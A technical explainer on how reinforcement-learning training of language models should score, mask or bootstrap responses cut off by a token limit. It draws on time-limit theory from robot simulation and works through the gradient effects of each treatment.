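# How reinforcement learning should treat language model outputs cut off by a token limit

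## What happens when a training response reaches the token limit

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text the model wrote itself. The model samples responses to a set of prompts, and a checking program or a second model scores them. The trainer, which is the software that turns scores into weight changes, then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every training run limits how many tokens the model may generate in one response. Some responses reach this token limit before they finish.

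Suppose a model is solving a maths problem whose answer is 204, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It tries one approach, drops it for a better one, and has reduced the problem to 180 + 24 when it reaches the limit. Generation stops before the model can add the numbers and state the result, so the checker finds no final answer to compare with the correct one. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a maths model under a limit of this size. Such a response received a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, "even if it would be correct if fully generated".

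A reward of 0 is fair for what the cut-off response delivered but wrong as a judgment of its reasoning. The trainer has only that number, so if other responses to the same problem did better, the update will make every token of this one less likely, including those in the good steps.

The share of responses that reach the limit, usually called the truncation rate, depends on the model and the limit. In the run that He and colleagues describe, about 40% of responses hit the 8K limit at the start of training. *PAEC* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, reports about 10% at the start under a limit of 3,072 tokens. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) reports a production training step with a limit of 100,000 tokens and a median response of 13,400, in which only 1.3% of responses reached the limit. The longest 1% of responses in that step still produced 4% of all the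 tokens, so cut-off responses made up a larger share of the tokens than of the responses. Some papers call the truncation rate the "clip ratio", which is easy to confuse with the clipping in PPO, explained below.

### Why there is a limit at all

Memory is one reason for limiting response length. While a model generates, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so a longer response takes up more of the accelerator's memory, and the weight update must process the whole sequence again. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists memory problems among the risks of very long responses, along with verbosity, accumulated errors and wasted computation.

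The other reason for a token limit is that it caps how long the trainer waits for responses. In synchronous training, the trainer updates the weights only after a full batch has come in, so it must wait for the slowest response. *EfficientRollout* (2026), a paper on faster generation, gives timings for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Half the requests finished within 13 seconds, 90% within 22 and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88, so the last 1% of requests added nearly a minute. Generation also takes up much of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of a synchronous step. (A rollout is one response, or one agent's whole trajectory, sampled during training.) The paper's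 own measurements were lower, at 49% on a production workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

Both reasons are unrelated to the maths problem. *PAEC* used a short limit because the researchers lacked the compute for a longer one. The training limit can also differ from the deployment limit, which applies when people use or test the model. He and colleagues began training with a limit of 8K tokens and tested the resulting model at 32K. The response that stopped at 180 + 24 would have had plenty of room to finish at the longer limit.

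### Generation as an episode

Reinforcement learning describes a task as an episode, a sequence of states, actions and rewards with a beginning and an end. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes the standard way to apply this to language models. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The model is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

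Rewards are sparse, meaning the reward is 0 for every token until the end, when the whole response gets one score $R$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many reinforcement learning problems use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. Language model training nearly always sets $\gamma = 1$, so a correct answer is worth as much after 8,000 tokens as after 80.

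A response can end because the model generates an end-of-sequence token or because the response reaches the token limit. The end-of-sequence token is part of the model's vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability at every step, so training can teach a model when to stop. The token limit is a counter in the generation software. In the example, the model's last token was part of a sum, and it would not have ended the response if the counter had been at 5,000. A cut-off response is one that reaches the limit without an end-of-sequence token.

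It is easy to lose sight of the difference. Yang and colleagues define an episode in one place as running until the end-of-sequence token "or maximum length", as though the two were interchangeable, and in another tie the end of an episode to the end-of-sequence token alone. Older reinforcement learning software had a similar blur. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a widely used library that connects learning algorithms to simulated tasks, and they note that its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate two signals:

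- Termination means that the episode is over in the task itself, typically because the agent has succeeded or failed. No further reward is possible, so the value of whatever comes afterwards is 0.
- Truncation means that data collection stopped although the episode could have gone on. More reward might have followed, so the algorithm should use an estimate of what the final state was worth.

A response that ends with its own end-of-sequence token has terminated, whether the answer is right or wrong. The response that stopped at 180 + 24 seems a clear case of truncation if the 8,192-token limit applies only during training, since a few more tokens would have earned a reward of 1. The case is less clear if users will impose the same limit. The theory of time limits in reinforcement learning depends on this distinction.

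A response that reaches the limit may still contain an answer. For example, a model may state its answer, start to double-check it, and run out of tokens halfway through. *GlyphBench* (2026), which uses small games to train language models, counts a cut-off response as correct in one evaluation if the answer can be extracted. An implementation therefore needs to determine separately why generation stopped and whether the text contains an answer.

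### From a reward to an update

The policy gradient connects scores to weights. It is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected reward, $J(\theta)$, goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled responses, $T$ is the number of tokens in a response, $p_t(\theta)$ is short for the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta)$ is the change to the weights that makes token $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The factor in front, $A$, is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than a baseline:

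$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the model writes token $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. $V(s)$ is the reward to expect from state $s$ before the model has picked its next token. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is positive when the token is better than average and negative when it is worse. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a step along the gradient should raise the probability of better-than-average actions and lower that of worse-than-average ones. It is unclear what advantage the tokens of a cut-off response should get, because nobody saw how the response would have ended.

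Nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ exactly, so a trainer has to estimate the advantage. One approach is to train a critic, also called a value function: a second network, or an extra output on the first, that looks at a partial response and predicts the reward to come. This is the usual arrangement in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot simulations and Atari games. PPO maximises

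$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the tokens in the batch, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2. Because of the minimum, moving the ratio further beyond this range doesn't increase the objective, which limits how far one batch can move the model.

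The estimate $\hat{A}_t$ usually comes from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, which is 0 except at the last token, and $V$ is now the critic's estimate. $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward changed when the model wrote token $t$, and the index $l$ counts forward from there to the end of the response. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate depends on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, it uses only the reward for token $t$ and takes the rest from the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses the actual rewards through the end of the response and subtracts the critic's prediction as a baseline, which removes most of the dependence on the critic's accuracy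 but adds noise.

The token limit affects one term in this formula, $V(s_{T+1})$, the value of the state after the last token. Suppose $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, and suppose the critic gave the maths problem a 0.5 chance of success at the start and 0.9 by the time the response had reached 180 + 24. If the trainer treats the cutoff as termination, the reward and the value afterwards are both 0, so the first token gets an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and training pushes its probability down. If the trainer treats the cutoff as truncation and keeps the critic's estimate, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and training pushes the probability up.

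Both conventions are in use. The original PPO algorithm collects data in fixed-length segments, often much shorter than an episode, and ends each segment's return estimate with the critic's value of the last state. In *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models from feedback, Lambert gives simplified sample code for GAE that sets the next value to 0 at the last token of every response, regardless of why the response ended.

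Many recent runs have no critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The mean is the group-relative baseline. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage, which goes into the same clipped objective as in PPO. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator is 0 and the group teaches the model nothing (implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). That includes a group in which every response ran into the limit and scored 0.

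If a group of eight responses has four correct answers, three wrong ones and one cut-off response scored as 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the cut-off response's advantage is −1. If that response had finished and scored 1, the mean would have been 0.625, the standard deviation about 0.48, and its advantage about +0.77. The advantages of the wrong answers would have moved from −1 to about −1.29, and those of the other correct answers from +1 to about +0.77. The score given to one unfinished response therefore affects the training signal for every other response in the group. This cannot happen as directly when a critic provides the baseline.

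### The treatments in use

Trainers handle cut-off responses in five main ways.

- Failure scoring gives the response the reward of a wrong answer, or a penalty. It is what happens when nobody writes a special rule, and *DAPO* (2025), which documents an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a punitive reward as its default.
- Masking, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering, removes the response's tokens from the training loss, so that they push the model in neither direction.
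- Value bootstrapping uses the critic's estimate at the cut-off point in place of the reward that the trainer never observed, as in the +0.4 above. Plain GRPO has no critic to supply one.
- Continuing later saves the unfinished response and resumes it in a subsequent training step. *TAILROLL* (2026) lists three systems that defer work in this way: APRIL, Kimi k1.5 and the partial rollout feature of the training library verl. The finished text is then slightly off-policy, as *DARTS* (2026) points out, meaning that older weights generated part of it.
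- Forcing an answer stops the reasoning and makes the response conclude. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), the method cuts the reasoning short and appends a brief stop-thinking sentence and a final answer, which gives the checker something to grade.

A run may need more than one of these methods. Systems that resume responses often interrupt them well before the token limit, because the batch already has enough finished responses. A response that has been resumed twice can still reach the limit, so the run also needs a rule for that case.

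## Deciding whether the limit is part of the task

A simulated robot learning to walk can run into the same problem as the model that stopped at 180 + 24. After a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, the simulator puts the robot back at the start, even if it was walking well and would have kept going. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that how a learning algorithm should treat such a reset depends on why the limit exists.

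Some tasks last a fixed time. If a robot has 300 steps to travel as far as it can, nothing it does after step 300 counts, so the limit ends the task just as a fall would. Pardo and colleagues call this a time-limited task. Other tasks, such as walking indefinitely, have no natural end. Researchers still reset the simulation regularly, because a robot that starts over many times encounters more varied situations. In such a time-unlimited task, the limit is only a way of collecting data. The robot would have earned more reward if the simulator had kept running, so the algorithm should count an estimate of that reward.

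### The two targets

A critic learns by moving its estimate for each state towards a target, which is a slightly better-informed estimate of the same quantity. The simplest target looks one step ahead. It adds the reward $r$ for the latest action to the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. For a time-limited task, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ended for any reason} \\ r + \gamma V(s', k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

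where $k$ is the number of steps left. For a time-unlimited task, it is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

In the time-limited formula, the value depends on $k$, the number of steps left, because the same position is worth less with five steps to go than with 200. The policy needs this number too, so Pardo and colleagues append the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the agent's observation. They call this time-awareness. The time-unlimited formula doesn't depend on the remaining time. At the limit, it still includes $V(s')$, the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues call keeping this term partial-episode bootstrapping.

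The same idea works for a whole stretch of an episode. If the limit falls $n$ steps after state $s_t$, then in a time-unlimited task

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right]$$

For a cut-off response with $\gamma = 1$, every term except the last is 0, so only the critic's estimate remains, such as the 0.9 at 180 + 24.

### What the agent learns in each case

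Pardo and colleagues use a small game, the Last Moment problem, to illustrate why an agent needs to know how much time is left. The game has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can never leave, and it receives a reward of -1 for each further step.

Suppose an episode lasts five steps. Jumping on the fifth step earns 1, jumping on the fourth earns 0, and jumping on the first earns 1 − 4 = −3. The best plan is to jump on the fifth step, but an agent without a clock can't do this. A looks the same at every step, so the agent has to use the same probability of jumping each time. Any probability above 0 gives a negative average reward, so the best it can do is stay put and earn nothing.

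If the five-step limit were only there for data collection, jumping would be a mistake at any time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to −100, so the target for jumping is 1 − 99 = −98, even on the fifth step. A time-limited learner gives the same jump a target of +1. Both targets are correct, because the task ends after the fifth step only for the time-limited learner.

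The Two-Goal Gridworld shows what happens when the learner gets the question wrong. An agent on a grid earns 50 for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left one. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps from a random starting cell. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each cell:

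- The time-aware version learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it was.
- The version with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the 50 from anywhere, which is the best policy if there is no limit.
- The standard version treated the limit as termination but had no clock. It always set off for the nearest goal, even with too little time to arrive.

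The behaviour of the standard version comes from values leaking backwards across the grid. A cell next to the larger goal is correctly worth 50 − 1 = 49. From any cell that isn't next to a goal, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, so a third of the time the episode ends with the move. The other two thirds of the time, the target includes the next cell's value:

$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

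With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cell two moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 31, a cell three moves away about 20, and a cell four moves away about 12. The last value should be 0, since the agent can't make four moves in three steps.

Pardo and colleagues point out that this leak occurs only with bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods avoid it because they use the rewards the agent actually collected. Nearly all training methods for language models are Monte Carlo, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, so they avoid the leak. But the designer still has to decide whether the limit is part of the task. A Monte Carlo learner without a clock still can't solve the Last Moment problem, and a trainer that scores a cut-off response 0 has treated the limit as terminal, with or without a critic.

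Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows the same contrast in a harder task. With a 300-step limit and the remaining time in its input, the robot learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The leap gains a little distance, and the fall that follows doesn't reduce the robot's reward because the episode is over. The same policy would be useless for a robot that has to keep going. When they instead bootstrapped at the limit, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

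A language model could also learn to act differently just before it reaches a limit. If it has 100 tokens left and no proof, it should state its best guess when the same limit will apply to users. But if users will allow another 20,000 tokens, this habit gives up answers that the model could have worked out.

A limit can also change decisions well before the last step. In another of Pardo and colleagues' games, a car in a slow queue can either wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The right choice depends on the distance to the exit and the time left, and the time-aware agent learned to adjust to both. Agents that weren't given the time left settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied between random seeds.

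### Why an unmarked limit gives conflicting targets

An unmarked limit, one that ends the episode but doesn't appear in the agent's observations, makes the learner average incompatible targets. Suppose a robot is balancing a pole perfectly, with a reward of 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 100 steps. Every step looks the same, so the critic has a single estimate, $V$, for all of them. The target is $1 + 0.99V$ on the first 99 steps and 1 on the last, and averaging these targets gives $V \approx 50$.

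That number is wrong for either task. The balanced pole is worth 100 with no limit, but with a limit of 100 steps its value falls from about 63 at the start to 1 on the last step. In a pole-balancing benchmark, Pardo and colleagues found that the time-aware critic learned this decline, while the standard critic learned a constant value.

The conflict also changes as the agent learns. With a limit of $N$ steps, an agent that never leaves its starting state will see an episode end there every $N$ steps, but an agent that always leaves at once never will. The apparent risk of termination therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, and old data goes out of date when that behaviour changes. Pardo and colleagues tested this with experience replay, in which a learner stores past steps and trains on them again. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, the standard learner got much worse as its store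 of old steps grew. When the learner bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but then the one without the remaining time stopped improving. They explain that a robot reaches the time limit often only once it is competent enough not to fall over early. At $\gamma = 1$, PPO without the remaining time often failed completely. On Hopper, one such agent learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright. Language model training normally uses $\gamma = 1$, so the results at that value are more worrying, at least if the model can't tell how much time is left.

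### Terminated and truncated in software

OpenAI Gym made this mistake easy because it returned a single signal, `done`, when an episode ended. It recorded whether a time limit was the cause in a separate field, which many programmers didn't know about. Version 0.26 replaced `done` with two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. In July 2022, developers at the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a deep version of Q-learning). The foundation's post, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, reports that only one of the four handled time limits correctly.

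The developers considered gentler changes, such as a special version of `done` that also carried the reason for the ending. They rejected it because old code would have kept running without an error and ignored the new information. With two separate signals, old programs fail and somebody has to fix them. The correct target is then one line of code, which the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives as

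`vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state`

The common mistake is to write `done` where this line has `terminated`.

Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper sets `truncated` when the limit is reached, but the Farama Foundation's tutorial makes an exception for a limit that is part of the task. Reaching such a limit counts as termination, and the observation must then include the remaining time. Choosing the right signal therefore requires deciding whether the limit is part of the task.

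Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the programmer treats the finish as a termination, the car can learn to cross the line at a speed that would send it into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects its return. Treating the finish as a truncation instead teaches the car to drive as though there were another lap, which is slower but safer.

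### How much the distinction has mattered in practice

The evidence from robot simulations is mixed. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the bootstrapping experiment with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different simulator. Averaging over ten runs, they found significant improvements, with the largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated animals that reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the others.

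Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once with PPO. Episodes lasted 20 seconds at 50 decisions per second, or again 1,000 steps. The critic could learn to predict falls but not time-outs, because its input didn't include the elapsed time. Bootstrapping at time-outs greatly reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground, though the robots could still learn to walk without it.

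In the largest study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks to measure the effect of over 50 design choices. One choice was whether to treat the last step before the limit as terminal or as an interruption. For an interruption, they set the final step's advantage to 0 and used the critic's current estimate as its target. The choice made no visible difference to performance, which they suggest is because the limit was high, at 1,000 steps. They advise that large limits need no special handling.

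That explanation can't be complete, since the studies that did find an effect also used 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah has no way to fail, so all its episodes run to the limit, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference on it. A shortage of episodes reaching the limit therefore can't fully explain the results either. The algorithms and data collection differed in many other ways, and none of these studies isolates the cause. For robots with a 1,000-step limit, correct handling takes almost no extra effort, and its benefit ranges from none to worthwhile.

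There are two reasons not to apply the advice about large limits directly to language models. The first is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in the large study, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, so an error in the value at step 1,000 hardly affects the first half of the episode. At $\gamma = 1$, the error carries back to the first token in full. The second is that the limit must be large relative to the responses. A 100,000-token limit that few responses reach may qualify, but the 8K limit in the run that He and colleagues describe does not.

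A short limit also causes a problem that no choice of target can fix. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the original versions, which had no early cutoff, agents typically needed a few thousand steps to get out the first time. A later version stopped every episode after 200 steps. An agent that never gets out within 200 steps never receives the reward for doing so, and bootstrapping can't help because the critic hasn't been trained on that reward either. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that the agent experiences enough of the task. A language model whose correct solutions all need 10,000 tokens would have the same problem under an 8K limit.

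### A response shows how long it is, but not how long it may become

A language model's state includes every token in the prefix (the text so far), so it determines how many tokens have been used. A robot, by contrast, can be in the same posture at step 20 and at step 280. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough when the limit never varies, because the remaining time follows by subtraction. Under a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens, an 8,000-token prefix always has 192 tokens left. The state is then well defined for the time-limited task, and the same prefix never gets one target far from the limit and another at the limit.

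This holds even when the limit covers the prompt and response together, as a context window does. The prompt is part of the state, so the number of tokens left can still be found by counting those already used.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, internally track how much more they will write. They trained a linear probe, a single layer that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the number of tokens remaining in the output. The probe beat a constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, its average error was about 37 tokens, against 70 for the constant guess. In a smaller model, the prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to revise its reasoning.

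So these models carry some information about how much they have left to write, which can differ from how much the limit allows. A model could be on course to write another 500 tokens when only 192 remain, and nothing in the text would show this. The limit is a setting in the generation software, so the model can learn about it only indirectly, through what happens to long responses in training.

Merzouk and colleagues excluded responses that reached the limit, because nobody knows how long those responses would have been. Using the length at the cutoff would have trained the probe to underestimate response length.

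Changing the limit during training can cause problems. Suppose a run starts with a limit of 8,192 tokens and later raises it to 16,384. The prefix that ends in "180 + 24" at the first limit scores 0 in the first stage, but in the second stage the response can continue for a few more tokens and score 1. A critic that has learned the first value has to unlearn it, and training that mixes responses from both stages gives the prefix two different targets. As with the balanced pole, the agent can't see something that affects the value, in this case the limit. Sometimes, though, the trainer wants the model to forget the old limit. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives 0 to every response over a limit and tightens the limit each round so that the model learns to compress its reasoning.

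When a trainer interrupts responses because the batch is full, the model can't predict the stop from the text alone. Treating such a stop as the end of the task makes little sense, since no user will ever impose it. Gholipour and colleagues say that methods using partial or early-stopped rollouts have to specify how an incomplete rollout contributes to learning. They describe truncation at a fixed limit as treating the shorter budget as part of the training setup, which leaves open whether the budget is part of the task.

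One remedy for a varying limit is to tell the model the limit, which restores the missing part of the state. *BudgetThinker* (2025) does this by inserting special tokens that mark how much of the budget has been used.

### Two things a cut-off response could be evidence about

Statisticians draw a similar distinction when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. They call those patients' survival times right-censored, because they know only a minimum for each. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, treating correct and incorrect finishes as competing events and a response that reaches the limit as censored.

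One of their examples is to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. They show three responses from Qwen3-8B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, ruled out 97 and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was testing small primes one at a time and had got to 43 when it reached the limit.

The model's success rate on this problem depends on whether the 4,096-token limit is part of the task. If it is, the model succeeded in one of three attempts, and the third response is an observed failure that should score 0. If the model could use as many tokens as it liked, it would succeed in one or two of the three, but we can't tell which without letting the third response continue, so scoring that response 0 would be a guess.

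Many training runs fall between the two, because users have a different limit from the one used in training. For He and colleagues' 32K test, the 8K training cutoff is a truncation and the 32K limit is a termination. The right value for a response that stops at 8K is therefore the chance that it would reach a correct answer within the next 24K tokens, or $V(s', k)$ with $k$ at about 24,000 in the notation of the time-limited target. A score of 0 is too low if the response could still have succeeded, while assuming unlimited room gives too high a value to a response that would have continued past 32K.

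Before choosing how to score, mask or estimate anything, the practitioner therefore has to find out whether the people who use or test the model will hold it to the same limit. The training code and the cut-off text don't contain this information. If an API stops every answer at 8,192 tokens, the limit is part of the task, but not if the limit exists because the training cluster ran short of memory.

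## What the policy gradient optimises under each treatment

A response earns a reward of 1 only if it finishes within the limit and its answer is right. He and colleagues use this to split the average reward on a prompt into two factors. When cut-off responses score 0,

$$J = p\,\bar r$$

where $p$ is the finish probability, the chance that a response ends within the limit, and $\bar r$ is the finished accuracy, the share of finished responses that are right. Training can raise $J$ by making the model finish more often, or by making it right more often when it does finish.

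One factor can rise while the other falls. Suppose a model finishes 60% of the time and gets 70% of its finished responses right, for an average reward of 0.42. If it learns to finish 90% of the time while its finished accuracy drops to 60%, the average reward rises to 0.54. Something like this happened in the run with the 8K limit. Over the first 100 steps, the truncation rate and finished accuracy both fell sharply, and overall training accuracy rose, mainly because of the drop in truncation. Finished accuracy began to recover slightly only after that. The model wasn't necessarily reasoning worse. Attempts that would have been cut off earlier in training now finished, and if those were mostly on harder problems, they would have lowered finished accuracy.

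### How hard each treatment pushes the model to finish

He et al. stop at the factorisation, but the update for each treatment follows from it in a few lines. The derivation is simplified by assuming that the current weights generated the responses, the group is large enough for its average reward to equal the expected reward, every token counts equally, and the trainer doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

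Write $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the change to the weights that makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. For any quantity $h$ that depends only on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,u] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[h]$$

because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, from this one piece of calculus. Now let $F$ be 1 for a finished response and 0 for a cut-off one, and let $R$ be the reward. The identity gives $\mathbb{E}[F u] = \nabla p$ and $\mathbb{E}[R u] = \nabla(p\bar r)$, and a constant times $u$ averages to zero. Each treatment then differs only in its advantage:

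- Failure scoring uses $R - p\bar r$. The baseline is a constant and drops out, so the update is $\nabla(p\bar r) = p\nabla\bar r + \bar r\nabla p$.
- Masking after the baseline counts cut-off responses as 0 in the group average and then sets their own advantages to 0. The advantage is $F(R - p\bar r)$, and the update is $\nabla(p\bar r) - p\bar r\nabla p = p\nabla\bar r + (1-p)\,\bar r\nabla p$.
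- Masking before the baseline leaves cut-off responses out of the average as well. The advantage is $F(R - \bar r)$, and the update is $\nabla(p\bar r) - \bar r\nabla p = p\nabla\bar r$.

All three updates have the form

$$p\,\nabla\bar r + c\,\bar r\,\nabla p$$

with $c = 1$ for failure scoring, $c = 1-p$ for masking after the baseline, and $c = 0$ for masking before it. The term with $\nabla\bar r$ makes finished responses more accurate, and $c$ sets how hard the update pushes the model to finish.

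At $c = 0$, training neither rewards nor penalises finishing. If the finish probability fell from 90% to 50% while accuracy on finished outputs stayed the same, the update would not counteract the drop. The truncation rate rose when He and colleagues tried this mask.

Masking after the baseline is computed keeps a fraction $1-p$ of the push that failure scoring would give, where $1-p$ is the prompt's truncation rate. If 40% of a prompt's responses hit the limit, the prompt gets 40% of that push. The push is strongest where most responses hit the limit, and it weakens as more of them finish.

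If longer reasoning raises the accuracy of finished responses but lowers the chance of finishing, a weaker push to finish within the limit can lead training to favour longer responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports results of this kind for coding models. The trainer masked responses at the maximum length by setting their advantages to zero. When it masked more of them, responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit.

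Setting some advantages to zero with a mask changes the objective, although subtracting a baseline doesn't. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that a baseline leaves the objective unchanged if, given the text so far, any extra information it uses is independent of the token whose advantage it adjusts. A mask doesn't meet this condition, because whether a response finishes depends on the tokens in it.

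*DAPO* doesn't make clear whether overlong filtering still counts cut-off responses in the group average. Taken literally, its description means masking these responses after computing the baseline. A reimplementation that instead deletes them from the batch before computing the baseline changes $c$ from $1-p$ to 0.

### A group of eight responses

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a prompt, of which three are right, two are wrong and three hit the limit. In this group $p = 5/8$ and $\bar r = 3/5$. The advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are:

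| Treatment | Right (3) | Wrong (2) | Cut off (3) | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | 0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 1 |
| Masking after the baseline | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Masking before the baseline | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Valuing each cut-off response at 0.5 | 0.4375 | −0.5625 | −0.0625 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of −1 for each cut-off response | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.67 |

Scoring the three cut-off responses as failures gives a baseline of 3/8, or 0.375. Masking them before computing the baseline leaves only the five finished responses in the average, which gives 3/5, or 0.6. Assigning each cut-off response a value of 0.5 gives a total reward of 4.5 and a baseline of 4.5/8, or 0.5625.

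The last two rows follow the same formula. If every cut-off response gets a fixed value $v$, the expected reward picks up an extra $v(1-p)$, whose gradient is $-v\nabla p$, so

$$c = 1 - \frac{v}{\bar r}$$

A value above the finished accuracy makes $c$ negative, and training then favours running into the limit.

Valuing the cut-off responses at $\bar r$ gives $c = 0$. In the group of eight, valuing them at 0.6 would produce a baseline of 0.6 and advantages of 0.4, −0.6 and 0, the same as masking before the baseline. This mask therefore amounts to assuming that unfinished responses would have been right as often as finished ones. That assumption is usually generous. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that long responses were more often wrong in its maths runs.

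The table also shows when running to the limit gives a higher advantage than finishing. Under failure scoring, a wrong answer and a cut-off response both get −0.375, so giving an answer is never worse than being cut off. Under masking before the baseline, a wrong answer gets −0.6 and a cut-off response gets 0, so the model does better to finish only when its chance of being right is above 60%. Finishing has zero advantage on average under this mask, but the model is rewarded for finishing selectively, which raises $\bar r$ without solving any more problems.

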